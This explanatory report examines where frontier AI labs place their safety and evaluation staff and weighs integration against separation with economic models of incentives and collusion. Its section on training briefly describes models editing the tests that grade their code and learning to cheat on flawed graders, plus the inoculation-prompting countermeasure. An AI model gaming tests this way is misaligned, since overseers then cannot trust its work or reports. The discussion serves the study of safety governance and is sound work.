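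Before the transfer, Google DeepMind advertised for a chemist to design and run evaluations of chemical risk in its Responsible Development and Innovation team. The advert, *Chemist*, described the role as "pivotal in deciding when and how" the company's most advanced systems are released. This team was probably part of the transfer, since the duties match. The job was a twelve-month fixed-term contract, and a chemist who hopes for a renewal has a reason to stay on good terms with management whichever part of the company the team belongs to.

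At about the same time, on 5 August, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced new leadership for the lab. According to Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who had run DeepMind, became its chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, long its chief technology officer, took charge. Kavukcuoglu now reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The article also reports that Shane Legg, another co-founder, leads the technical AGI safety teams. This gives the safety researchers a senior ally, though Legg also recruits staff and plans the lab's long-term path to AGI. In 2025 Google DeepMind had listed Anca Dragan, Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr as the safety team's leaders, alongside Legg. The exact reporting line between Shah and Kavukcuoglu is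 not public.

Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels left Shah's team in the summer of 2026 and then warned publicly about AI. Chughtai left in July, and Engels followed and joined METR. According to Kiến Thức, both were worried about how quickly AI is advancing compared with work on alignment. Engels had very much enjoyed his job at DeepMind. Their departures are therefore weak evidence about where the lab should put its safety staff.

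### Meta and Microsoft

Meta and Microsoft each broke up a responsibility team in 2023, with opposite effects on where the remaining specialists worked. Meta had a central Responsible AI team that examined its systems for harms such as bias. The Information reported in November 2023 that Meta had split up the team, moving most members to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI across the company. The change kept the specialists close to the products but left them without a shared team.

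Microsoft eliminated a team that worked with product staff but kept its central Office of Responsible AI, which Natasha Crampton led and which writes rules for the whole company. The eliminated team, called ethics and society, helped designers and engineers apply the company's AI principles to their products. Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had cut it during a round of 10,000 layoffs. The team had about 30 members in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 had already reduced it to about seven. At that time, a Microsoft vice president told the team that senior executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Unnamed former employees told Platformer that product staff often did not know how to apply the Office of Responsible AI's principles, and that the ethics team's job had been to show them.

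A change like Meta's can leave nobody responsible for risk as a whole, which is also a concern with OpenAI's Preparedness team. After a change like Microsoft's, a central office can write good rules that engineers ignore or misunderstand. Neither Meta's team nor Microsoft's focused mainly on catastrophic risks, so these cases are weak evidence of what happens when a lab moves the people who test models for cyberattack or weapons risks.

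Meta now keeps its known safety teams inside Meta Superintelligence Labs, the organisation that builds its models. Alexandr Wang has led the lab since he joined Meta as chief AI officer in June 2025, according to Meta's *Alexandr Wang*. Summer Yue followed him from Scale AI, the data company he had founded, to work on alignment and safety, as TBPN Digest's *Meta's Super Intelligence Lab talent surge* (2025) reports. She became the lab's director of safety and alignment.

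Meta's job adverts show some of the structure below her. *AI Research Scientist* is for a role on the lab's Safety Alignment team, developing alignment techniques that "empower Meta's most ambitious AI capabilities". *Research Engineer Safety System Evaluation and Foundation* describes another team in the lab, which builds tools for safety evaluation, monitoring and rapid responses to new risks. Its engineers test whether models follow Meta's safety policies and help integrate protections into products, so the same team builds safeguards and evaluates safety. The adverts don't make clear who tests for severe risks such as weapons development.

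In June 2026 the lab hired Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, three founders of the AI security start-up Virtue AI, along with some of the start-up's other staff. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) describes the hires as an effort to strengthen security around AI agents. Meta is evidently willing to pay for safety and security expertise, but everyone in these accounts works in Wang's organisation, and Meta has not disclosed a separate safety function that could challenge him.

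Microsoft has not made clear where the alignment researchers and evaluators for its own models sit, or whether they report to Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who has run Microsoft AI since March 2024. Suleyman set up a separate Ethics and Society unit while he was at DeepMind. At Microsoft, he is in charge of consumer products such as the Copilot assistant, and he also wrote the company's draft code of conduct for keeping frontier models under human control, according to Observer.

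### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Until February 2026, co-founder Jimmy Ba led both research and safety at xAI, the lab that Elon Musk founded and that makes the Grok chatbot. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Ba announced his departure on 10 February, during a wave of exits in which two co-founders and at least six other researchers left within weeks. Because Ba held both jobs, there was no separate head of safety to challenge the head of research. Public sources do not identify a successor to Ba as head of safety.

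The best-known description of safety at xAI comes from an unnamed former employee, who told The Verge that "Safety is a dead org at xAI" (*What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, 2026). Futurism's *Safety Last* repeats another claim from the same reporting, that the company had "zero safety whatsoever". The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports that former staff also claimed Musk regarded safety measures as censorship and deliberately pushed for a less restricted model. Musk described some of the departures from xAI as part of a restructuring to speed up the company's work.

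These widely repeated claims all come from the same few people. Ha (2026), in *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?*, notes that The Verge relied on two sources and that at least one had left before the February wave. Both were anonymous, and people who leave a company in frustration may exaggerate. MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026) went further, saying that Musk had dismantled an internal safety department, but the quotation about a "dead org" could equally describe a neglected team or a dissolved one. Musk's reply that safety is everyone's job does not show how many people work on it.

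Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, has made a similar complaint under his own name in a lawsuit against the company in a California state court. He alleges that he repeatedly told his supervisors xAI was failing to prioritise safety in developing Grok, and that it fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety problems to its leadership, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). A lawsuit gives only one side, but Kim's includes specific dates and events that xAI can contest. If his account is accurate, he had no protected way to reach senior leaders without going through his managers, which is a more specific failing than a lack of interest in safety.

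Safe Superintelligence is equally integrated, but for very different reasons. Ilya Sutskever, who had co-led Superalignment at OpenAI, founded the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In their founding statement, they wrote that they would treat safety and capability together as technical problems, and advance capability as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Safe superintelligence would be their only product, which they believed would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure.

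Separating safety staff from core research would make little sense under that plan, because making the system safe is supposed to be part of inventing it. Safe Superintelligence might therefore be organised much like xAI was under Ba, with the same leaders responsible for both and nobody whose only job is to object. Yet Safe Superintelligence's founders made safety its stated purpose, while former xAI employees accuse that company of ignoring safety. Anthropic was founded on concern about AI risk, and its alignment researchers also seem to report through research. Integration alone therefore cannot show that a lab is indifferent to safety.

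But a founding purpose doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Someone at Safe Superintelligence has to judge whether safety is still ahead of capability, and someone has to slow the research if it isn't. The company has not disclosed who would do either. Researchers judging their own progress could be sincere and still too optimistic, even without the pressure of a product launch.

The table gives the latest dated information for each lab. Any person listed is the most senior one whom public sources connect mainly with safety, but the lab may have someone more senior whom it has not named.

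| Lab | Date of information | Alignment research | Dangerous-capability evaluation | Most senior person with safety as a sole duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 (alignment reporting line); March 2026 (red team) | In research, reportedly under the chief science officer | Cyber: Frontier Red Team, under Jack Clark. Other risks: not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | July to September 2026 | AGI Safety and Alignment Team, inside the lab | Spread across DeepMind and other Google teams; the responsibility team was due to move to global affairs | Rohin Shah, head of AGI safety and alignment |
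| Meta | July 2025 to June 2026 | Safety Alignment team, inside Meta Superintelligence Labs | General safety evaluation: inside the same lab. Severe risks: not disclosed | Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment |
| Microsoft | March 2023 (central office); September 2026 (Microsoft AI) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Natasha Crampton, head of the Office of Responsible AI in 2023; current position not confirmed |
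| xAI | February 2026 | Not disclosed; Jimmy Ba led both research and safety until he left | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Combined with core research | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

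## What speaks for putting safety staff inside research teams?

Most labs that have disclosed where their alignment researchers work keep them close to core research. Some reasons concern the work itself, such as how early safety staff learn of a flaw and whether they can fix it from outside the research team. Others concern how engineers treat a department with "safety" in its name.

### Finding flaws during training

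A lab first pretrains a model to predict text from a very large collection, then uses post-training to shape how it answers questions and carries out tasks. Suppose that in the second week of post-training, a researcher notices the model editing the tests that grade its code instead of fixing the code. The team can return to a checkpoint from before the behavior appeared, repair the grader and resume training, losing a few days of computing.

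If someone discovers the same habit ten days before launch, several more rounds of training have already built on it. The lab must repeat those rounds or add a filter that catches the habit without removing it. By then it has probably promised customers a date, so managers have more reason to explain away a flaw that could now delay the launch.

In July 2026, Mark Chen relied on this argument when he promised to involve OpenAI's safety staff earlier. The argument is plausible, but he gave no figures for the saving, and it applies only to flaws that someone can recognise early. Some flaws appear only in the finished model, or when users connect it to tools that the lab never tried.

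Safety staff can also learn of a flaw early without sharing a boss with the researchers. Goodfire's employees at OpenAI, for example, should be able to do so. Integrated staff have the advantage of being able to change the run themselves, whereas an outsider has to persuade someone else to do it.

Early involvement can also make safety researchers less impartial. If developers keep training a model until it passes a particular test, the training may have removed the bad behavior, or only the instances that the test detects. A safety researcher who helped with the fix will be inclined to believe the first explanation, so someone else needs to run a test that the developers have not seen.

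### Alignment methods that change the model

Much alignment research produces training methods, so somebody has to apply them during training. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to make ChatGPT.

Staff start with a pretrained model and usually train it further on example answers written by people. The model then gives several answers to the same prompt, and human raters choose the ones they prefer. From many such choices, the staff train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what a rater would choose. It gives each answer a score $r$, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

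$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A two-point lead therefore means A should win about 88% of the time. In the last step, the main model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model discourages the main model from producing strange text that the reward model overrates.

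An alignment researcher who wants a model to admit uncertainty more often has to change the raters' instructions, the reward model or the training run. Someone outside the research organisation can test the model and suggest changes, but cannot make them.

Inoculation prompting, a newer method that researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere described in October 2025, depends even more on access to the training run. It addresses a side effect of training on tasks with flawed graders. For example, if a coding task accepts any program that passes a few tests, the model may learn to write code that works only for those tests. Training then rewards cheating, and the model may start to cheat in other work too.

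The researchers first find the tasks that reward the unwanted behaviour. They then add an explicit instruction to the training prompts to behave that way, such as an instruction to write code that passes only the given tests. The model still earns its reward by cheating, but it is now following an instruction, so the training pushes it less towards cheating without one. Before people use the model, the researchers remove the instruction and check how the model behaves. In the published experiments, models trained this way misbehaved less than models trained on the same data without the instruction.

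Inoculation prompting has to be used during training. It also requires knowing which of a lab's many training tasks have flawed graders, and the people who built the tasks are most likely to know that.

The argument applies to only some alignment research, though. Much interpretability work examines a model without changing it. Outside researchers can also develop a training method on small, openly available models and hand it to a lab. Someone who controls the training run has to apply the method, but the person who invents it or checks whether it worked doesn't have to report to the head of research.

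### When safety work also improves the product

RLHF was a commercial success as well as an alignment method. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model.) A head of research will readily fund safety work that also improves the product. Integrated staff may therefore drift towards such projects and neglect those that only reduce harm.

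In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied how far safety and capability overlap. They collected 26 chat models' scores on twelve tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. Using principal component analysis, they reduced each model's scores to a single capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation. They then checked whether the models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on tests that researchers use to measure safety.

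In the table, 100% would mean that a more capable model always did better on the safety test, and −100% that it always did worse. Ren and colleagues counted correlations under 40% as low. For comparison, the math sections of two American college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, correlate at 81.5%.

| What the safety test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
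| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Not repeating common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Answering hard science questions, for research on supervising stronger models | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not echoing the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP, biosecurity part | −87.5% |

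Scores on around half of the safety tests in the study largely tracked general capability, so a lab could improve them just by training a bigger model. The paper calls presenting such gains as safety progress "safetywashing". It cites Google DeepMind, which reported its score on a bias test as a safety result. DeepMind used a version of the test where the questions have clear answers, and scores on that version had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

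The paper also suggests why the drift might go unnoticed inside a lab. Other researchers often label work as safety research simply because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. An integrated team could therefore spend a year on projects from the top half of the table, and its manager could honestly report a year of safety work.

But Ren and colleagues studied tests, and did not compare labs that put safety staff inside research teams with labs that keep them separate. They noted that academics applying for grants have a similar reason to describe capability research as safety research, so a separate reporting line might not solve the problem. The models they used, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are long out of date, and the correlations may have changed as labs adopted new training methods.

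A high correlation doesn't make a technique worthless either. Researchers can test whether a technique improves safety by comparing the same model with and without it. According to the paper, this would help, but people are unlikely to keep making the comparison once a test becomes popular.

Later evidence of drift is mostly anecdotal. Rohin Shah's team at Google DeepMind gives a reasonable research reason for moving towards work on Gemini, but an employer focused on products would also welcome the move. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the research reason or the employer's interests mattered more, and the team might not be sure either.

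Drift toward product work would do the most harm in the areas at the bottom of the table. In the study, more capable models had more knowledge that could help a weapons maker and were more likely to echo the user's opinions. Most customers wouldn't pay to have knowledge about dangerous pathogens removed, and removing it might make the model worse at legitimate biology. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting every new safety test's correlation with capability. A lab could use that figure to see whether its integrated staff were neglecting work that the product doesn't need.

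### Access to models, chips and unwritten knowledge

Integrated staff can study a model before its release. A researcher who has only last year's public model may solve a problem that the newest model no longer has, or miss a problem that has just appeared. Tomek Korbak needed OpenAI's newest models and their training records to investigate those models' chains of thought.

Safety staff inside research teams may also find it easier to get computing power. They can ask for unused chips, or add a measurement to a training run that is going ahead anyway. They can also argue for chips when research teams compete for them, but they can still lose, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did.

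Integrated staff also learn things that nobody writes down. Researchers remember which dataset they patched in a hurry, which grader is easy to fool and which odd result everyone dismissed. An evaluator in another building may never think to ask about the weak grader, but one who hears about it over lunch knows where to look for cheating by the model.

Safety staff who work closely with researchers can learn things the researchers forgot to record. This is a better argument for closeness than access to models, logs or chips, because a lab can guarantee that access to a separate team with a written rule. But safety staff can pick up unrecorded knowledge by sharing an office with researchers, so it isn't a reason to put both groups under the same manager.

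### Trust between safety staff and researchers

After OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, several AI safety experts told The Information that separating the team from the rest of research might have been a problem all along, partly because this can create an us-versus-them dynamic.

Such a division could deepen over time. Researchers who meet safety staff only to hear objections start telling them less, and later. Knowing less, the safety staff assume the worst and object more often, which confirms the researchers' opinion of them. Researchers are more likely to volunteer a bad result to safety staff if they have spent a month fixing a bug together.

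Superalignment is an awkward example of this because the team was already part of research. If it was divided from other researchers, a separate boss did not cause the division. The cause may have been the team's own name, its own leaders, or the chips it was promised, which other researchers could not have used.

The Information also wrote that critics had good reason to doubt that OpenAI's new structure would give safety enough priority, partly because it seemed to give Sam Altman more direct power. Researchers and safety staff may get on better in such a structure but be less able to resist the chief executive.

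Trust can also make an evaluator's job harder. After months of working with the people who trained a model, an evaluator may hesitate to write that it isn't ready, even if their manager would not object. Some friction between the evaluator and the team probably means the evaluator is finding problems.

### Does a safety department let everyone else stop caring?

An engineer who notices something odd might assume that the safety department will deal with it. If there is no such department, the engineer has to act. Elon Musk made this argument bluntly in February 2026, after former xAI employees complained about safety at the company. According to thezvi's blog post *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Musk replied on X that "everyone's job is safety" and called a separate safety team a "fake department with no power". He added that Tesla and SpaceX have no safety team, yet make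 the safest car and the safest rocket.

The claim about SpaceX is wrong. In *Statement of Dr. Hans Koenigsmann* (2018), Koenigsmann, then SpaceX's vice president for build and flight reliability, told a US House committee about the company's "system safety experts", who analyse how parts could fail, how serious each failure would be and how likely an accident is. thezvi adds that SpaceX has a flight safety team and a mission assurance team, which checks that a rocket and its spacecraft are ready to fly.

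In March 2012, SpaceX went further and set up an independent panel of outside experts to help make its crewed spacecraft safe, as Boucher (2012) reported in *SpaceX Announces Independent Safety Advisory Panel for Commercial Crew*. The panel included former astronauts and was to review the Dragon capsule and the Falcon 9 rocket objectively, according to *SpaceX Taps Space Experts to Review Private Spaceship Safety*. Musk welcomed the panel at the time, saying its experts would provide important insights.

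Government agencies also check SpaceX. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally licenses SpaceX's flights launch by launch and may attach safety conditions, according to the company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX generally needs a new or modified licence when it changes the vehicle, launch site or flight path.

NASA adds another check when its astronauts are on board. An official said in an interview published by NASA that SpaceX and Boeing own their designs, while the agency checks that the designs meet its requirements. A NASA safety panel also publicly urged SpaceX to stay focused on crew safety after a series of anomalies, according to SpaceNews' *NASA panel calls on SpaceX to “maintain focus” on Dragon safety*.

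Musk's claim about Tesla is harder to settle. thezvi points out that the company has an Environmental, Health and Safety team, but teams with that name usually look after workers and factories, so its existence does not show who decides whether a Tesla is safe to drive. thezvi also disputes that Tesla makes the safest car, reporting that four chatbots, including Musk's own Grok, named Mazda or Volvo instead, but this is poor evidence.

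Tesla has an outside regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets safety standards for cars sold in the United States, investigates defects and can order recalls. American carmakers certify for themselves that a new model meets the standards, so the regulator does much of its checking after the cars are on the road. Tesla's position is therefore closer than SpaceX's to that of an AI lab.

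SpaceX has owned xAI, which makes Grok, since 2 February 2026. Even if SpaceX had no safety staff, its record with rockets would not show that xAI could do without them, because nothing in its filing suggests that Grok faces the scrutiny that a Falcon 9 does. According to the filing, SpaceX must obtain a licence before launching a rocket. For AI, the filing describes rules that are still changing, including laws in California and New York that may require transparency and incident reports, but no licence for each model. Governments do sometimes look at a model before its release. Engadget wrote that the US government had approved GPT-5.6 before OpenAI launched it.

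Musk seems to want someone other than a model's developers to check it. In July 2026 he proposed that leading AI companies review one another's most advanced models before release, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says rival AI labs should peer review frontier models* (2026). xAI's job advert *Manager, Safety Operations* includes a warning that applicants may see violent threats and pornography, so the job probably involves moderating content more than judging the dangers of new models.

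A reasonable argument for merging is that a separate safety team that can only write memos may reassure the public and let engineers stop worrying about safety without changing any decision. But a company can fix that by giving the team more power. Abolishing the team creates another problem, because when everyone shares a duty, each person can reasonably expect someone else to carry it out, and nobody has time set aside for it.

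Once safety staff join research teams, it is also unclear who should answer for a failure. TNW observed that when OpenAI had a named team for catastrophic risk, regulators, reporters and the company's own staff could hold that team to account. thezvi agrees with Musk that safety should be everyone's job, but compares it to security and documentation, which also concern everyone and still need people who work mainly on them.

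Former xAI employees described roughly this failure to The Verge, saying that engineers put changes straight into the product and that for a long time no human reviewed them. The organisation chart Musk shared on X showed no safety team. Grok had meanwhile generated sexualised images of children, according to The Decoder. One former employee partly blamed the dismissal of a safety team for Grok's turn towards sexual content. But Musk had also wanted a less restricted model, so the missing team may not have been the main cause.

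SpaceX, however, wrote in its June 2026 filing that it uses automated filters and human review to enforce content policies across its platforms. If this is true, the claim that xAI has "zero safety whatsoever" is too strong. But content moderation is only one part of safety work, and the filing's description of it does not show who at xAI decides whether a new model is too dangerous to release.

Making safety a shared duty also leaves anyone who acts on it at risk of being fired. The engineer suing xAI over his dismissal now heads an AI safety think tank, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). If his allegations are true, xAI fired him for acting on the duty that Musk assigns to everyone. A member of a safety team can at least say that raising such concerns is their job.

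### Which safety work belongs in research

There is a good case for integrating safety staff who do alignment research that changes how a lab trains its models. These researchers need access to the training run, and they benefit from working beside the people who built its tasks and graders. The main danger is that their work drifts away from safety, but a lab can watch for that without moving them to a separate team.

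There is a similar case for building safeguards inside research teams. Refusal training is part of post-training, and the people who build a filter or a monitor need to know how the model tends to misbehave and how the product works. But the people who build a safeguard are not the best people to attack it, because they are likely to try the attacks they had in mind when they designed it.

Help from the people who trained a model makes tests for dangerous capabilities better, because an evaluator who prompts the model badly or gives it the wrong tools will underestimate what it can do. The evaluator does not need their help to decide whether the result is alarming, and the people who trained the model have reasons to hope that it isn't.

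Integration has least to offer when someone has to judge whether a model may ship. The chance to fix a flaw early has passed, and the judgement involves no training. A rule can give the reviewer the necessary access to the model and its records. Close friendships with the developers make an unwelcome answer harder to give, and shared responsibility is of little use when one person has to decide. When SpaceX was preparing to fly astronauts, Koenigsmann told Congress that the company would launch them only when both it and NASA were ready, so the decision was not left to SpaceX's engineers alone.

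## What speaks for keeping safety work separate?

The case for separating safety staff is strongest in judging whether a model may ship, where integration helps least. Even careful, honest people tend to read an ambiguous result more hopefully when they are responsible for a launch date, and a lab can predict this from the incentives its pay and promotions give them. Economists have studied the same problem in schools, courts and building firms, and their models make it fairly clear what has to be true for separation to help.

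### Harm that lands on somebody else

When a lab delays a model, much of the damage falls on the head of research. The missed date counts against her at her annual review, and a rival may launch first. If the lab launches and the model later helps someone break into a hospital's network, the lawyers deal with the claims, the sales staff lose customers and the patients suffer most. Little of this affects the research budget, and it may happen a year later, when she has moved to another job.

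Take some invented numbers, in millions of dollars. Delaying a model costs the company 10 and removes a possible harm. If the company launches and the harm occurs, it loses 100. The research division feels the whole cost of a delay but only 30 of the harm. If it weighs only what it feels, it will delay when the chance of harm, $p$, satisfies

$$30p > 10, \quad \text{that is, } p > 33\%$$

The company as a whole should delay when $100p > 10$, which means when $p$ is above 10%. When $p$ is between 10% and 33%, the division launches models that the company would do better to hold back.

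A manager who launches at a 20% risk causes no loss four times in five, and her record then looks just like a careful manager's. Charging the division the full 100 after a loss, though the simplest remedy, would therefore usually not penalize the risk she took. Charging her afterward also does little if the loss is far larger than what a company can take from one person's pay.

### Paying for what the lab can measure

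*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains how rewarding the measurable part of a job can damage the rest of it. One example is a teacher whose pay depends on her pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills, but curiosity and creative thinking are much harder to measure, so a bonus for scores makes her spend more time on the tests and less on everything else.

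In their model, an employer pays a wage $w = \alpha x + \beta$, where $x$ is measured performance, $\alpha$ is the bonus rate and $\beta$ is a fixed salary. The worker divides her attention between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and an hour on either takes the same effort. She will do a certain amount of work without any bonus, and will divide it as the employer asks. Under these assumptions, any bonus leads her to give the measured task all her attention, because the unmeasured task pays nothing extra. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract sets $\alpha$ to zero and pays only the fixed salary. This holds even if the worker doesn't mind financial risk.

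When a head of research is also responsible for release safety, one part of the job is easier to measure than the other. Anyone can count launches and compare benchmark scores, but it is much harder to measure how careful someone was, since a launch may have gone well because of care or luck.

The lab could judge a manager less on launches, but it controls only part of her reward. She would still benefit from shipping products through a higher share price, a stronger reputation and job offers from rivals.

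An employer could also split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider two equally able workers and many small tasks. They find that the employer does best by giving one worker the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other the tasks that are easiest to measure. The worker with the measurable tasks gets stronger bonuses and works harder, while her colleague gets weaker bonuses and a lighter load. The employer can then strongly reward measurable output without drawing anyone away from the hard-to-measure work.

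This seems to favor a separate safety function on fixed salaries, but the model leaves out any benefit from doing related tasks together, which is the main argument for integration. It also assumes the employer can divide tasks at will, which Holmstrom and Milgrom concede may be impossible where a worker can always trade attention to detail for speed. A lab can give the final evaluation to someone else, but the researcher who sets up a training run will always decide how carefully to do it. Their result therefore supports separating evaluation and release advice much more than separating alignment research.

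Computing power goes to measurable work for similar reasons. In the week before a launch, moving chips from a safety experiment to the main model brings a gain that everyone can see within days. The experiment's result is delayed, but nobody misses it because nobody has it yet. Each temporary move can be sensible, but a lab that launches every few months is nearly always preparing a launch, so the experiment may never run.

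Mark Chen's July 2026 memo to OpenAI staff described a schedule of this kind. aidatumpoint argued in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* that the memo named speed as both the source of the problem and the reason safety could not slow it, but a single sentence is weak support for that reading. A separate budget would protect safety experiments from such pressure only if research managers could not borrow from it and the lab kept its promise, which OpenAI seems not to have done with Superalignment.

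### Which findings are welcome?

Staff learn what their managers want by watching who gets promoted. Suppose two evaluators report to a head of research. One finishes on time and finds nothing alarming. The other reports a dangerous result, which delays the launch by a week, and then discovers that a fault in the test caused the result. The manager gives the first a bigger raise. That could be defended on merit, but their colleagues still notice. By the third launch, an evaluator may check a worrying result many more times than a reassuring one before reporting it.

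In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper that became a journal article the next year, Tirole (1985) studied what happens when a supervisor and a worker agree to hide information from the owner who employs them. The owner hires the supervisor to find out how productive the worker is. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof, which she can hide but cannot fake. If the proof would cost the worker money, he is willing to pay her part of that money to hide it, so the owner has to make honest reporting at least as attractive to her. Tirole concluded that such coalitions may considerably reduce both supervisors' effort and communication within an organisation.

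When Tirole's model is applied to a lab, the board is the owner, the evaluator is the supervisor, and the team that trained the model is the worker. In a merged lab, the team's manager sets the evaluator's pay and can legally use it to reward silence, so the team doesn't need to offer cash. Tirole's model also assumes that the two sides can trust each other to keep the bargain, which is easier for people who expect to work together for years. A separate reporting line removes the manager's control over pay, but not the influence of friendship, company stock or the hope of a research job later.

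Evaluators can also avoid bad news by not looking for it. This is probably the more realistic danger in a lab, because hiding a result breaks a rule, while an evaluator who chooses an easy test can blame a lack of time. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added this possibility to Tirole's model by letting the worker pay the supervisor to stop monitoring. They found that the owner can ignore this kind of collusion when monitoring is cheap and likely to produce information. Thorough tests of a frontier model for cyberattack skills take expert time and many chips, so a lab shouldn't count on meeting that condition.

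### Why one investigator may not look for both sides

Asking one evaluator to collect the reasons both for and against a launch may work badly, even if a head of research does it to be fair. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) shows why, and its theory helps explain why many courts hear a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, each arguing one side, even though the trial aims to find the truth.

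*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the model simply. A decision-maker chooses between two opposite courses and a middle one. For a lab, these might be a general release, no release, and a limited release to selected customers. If evidence turns up for only one of the opposite courses, she chooses that course. If evidence turns up for both or neither, she chooses the middle one. She can see the evidence but can't base a contract on it, because no outsider could verify it. She can therefore reward investigators only according to the decision.

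Suppose that searching for evidence on one side takes a week and succeeds 40% of the time (these numbers are invented too). A single investigator earns a bonus whenever the decision moves away from the middle. Searching one side gives him a 40% chance of the bonus, and searching both raises it only to 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 48%, because finding evidence on both sides leaves the decision in the middle. For those eight extra percentage points to justify a second week of work, the bonus has to equal 12.5 weeks' pay, so on average he collects six weeks' pay for two weeks' work. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no bonus of this kind would persuade him to do both.

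With two investigators, each earns a bonus only when the decision goes their way. Each has a 24% chance of that if they search and no chance if they don't, so a bonus of about 4.2 weeks' pay is enough to make searching worthwhile. Together they cost two weeks' pay on average for two weeks' work. *Partisan Advocates*, a later article in the Bulletin of Economic Research, extends the theory to contracts that can reward the information itself, and still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial experts.

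Every lab's research division is already a well-staffed advocate for launching, and a separate safety office would argue the other side. But in the theory, the office only argues its case, and someone above both sides who wants to get the decision right makes it, so the theory doesn't show that the office should have authority to stop a launch. The version by Beniers and colleagues also assumes that investigators can't forge or conceal evidence, whereas real advocates can exaggerate and leave things out.

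The timing of the two searches also matters. Beniers and colleagues compare advocates who work at the same time with advocates who take turns, as when a spending ministry asks for money and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. Taking turns costs less, because the decision-maker can base the second advocate's reward on what the first found. But it either takes longer or, when time is short, uncovers less. A safety office that starts testing only when the researchers declare a model finished is taking turns, and if the launch date is already fixed, it will probably uncover less.

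### Somebody to ask afterwards

A named office also gives the board someone to question after an accident. Its head can say what she knew and when she objected.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also supports making one person responsible for each task, for a less familiar reason than the worry that shared duties get neglected. Anyone responsible for a task risks being blamed for bad luck, and an employer has to pay people for taking that risk, so making two people responsible for the same task means paying twice. The result assumes small tasks and interchangeable workers, so it isn't an argument against having two teams test the same AI model, but it does suggest that one of them should be responsible for the final advice.

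A separate safety office that puts its advice in writing lets the board check how good that advice is. After ten launches, directors can compare the office's warnings with what happened. They can't do this if a head of research weighs the risks privately and announces only her decision. However, a head of safety who can only advise, but whom the public still holds responsible, is a convenient scapegoat.

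### When does a separate office do better?

In this example, the company from the first example has a separate safety office that can stop launches. Because preventing harm is its job, the office counts the full loss of 100 if harm occurs, but only 2 of the 10 lost to a delay. It therefore stops any launch with a chance of harm above 2%. But it works further from the model and notices only half of the warnings, while the research division in a merged lab notices them all. For now, we assume that a model ships if the office notices nothing.

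At a 20% chance of harm, the merged division launches, at an expected cost to the company of 20 (20% of 100). The separate office notices half of such warnings and delays, which costs 10. It misses the other half, where the expected cost is still 20, so its average is 15. At a 50% chance of harm, the merged division delays, which costs 10. The separate office again misses half the warnings, and each miss has an expected cost of 50, so its average is 30. At 5%, a delay costs more than the risk it removes. The merged division launches at an expected cost of 5, while the separate office needlessly delays half of these launches, which raises its average to 7.5.

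Separation therefore does better on ambiguous warnings but worse on clear ones and false alarms. If the office notices a share $q$ of the warnings, its expected loss is $10q + 100p(1-q)$ for any risk $p$ above 2%. The table shows how this loss changes as $q$ rises.

| Chance of harm | Merged | Separate, notices 50% | Separate, notices 75% | Separate, notices 90% | Separate, notices all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
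| 5% (false alarm) | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 20% (ambiguous) | 20 | 15 | 12.5 | 11 | 10 |
| 50% (clear) | 10 | 30 | 20 | 14 | 10 |

When the office notices more warnings, it handles every kind better except false alarms, which it handles worse because it stops more launches that should have gone ahead. If the three kinds of warning are equally common, the office has to notice about 89% of them to do better overall than the merged division. If eight warnings in ten are ambiguous and each of the other two kinds accounts for one, the office does better even when it notices only half, with an average loss of 15.75 against the merged division's 17.5.

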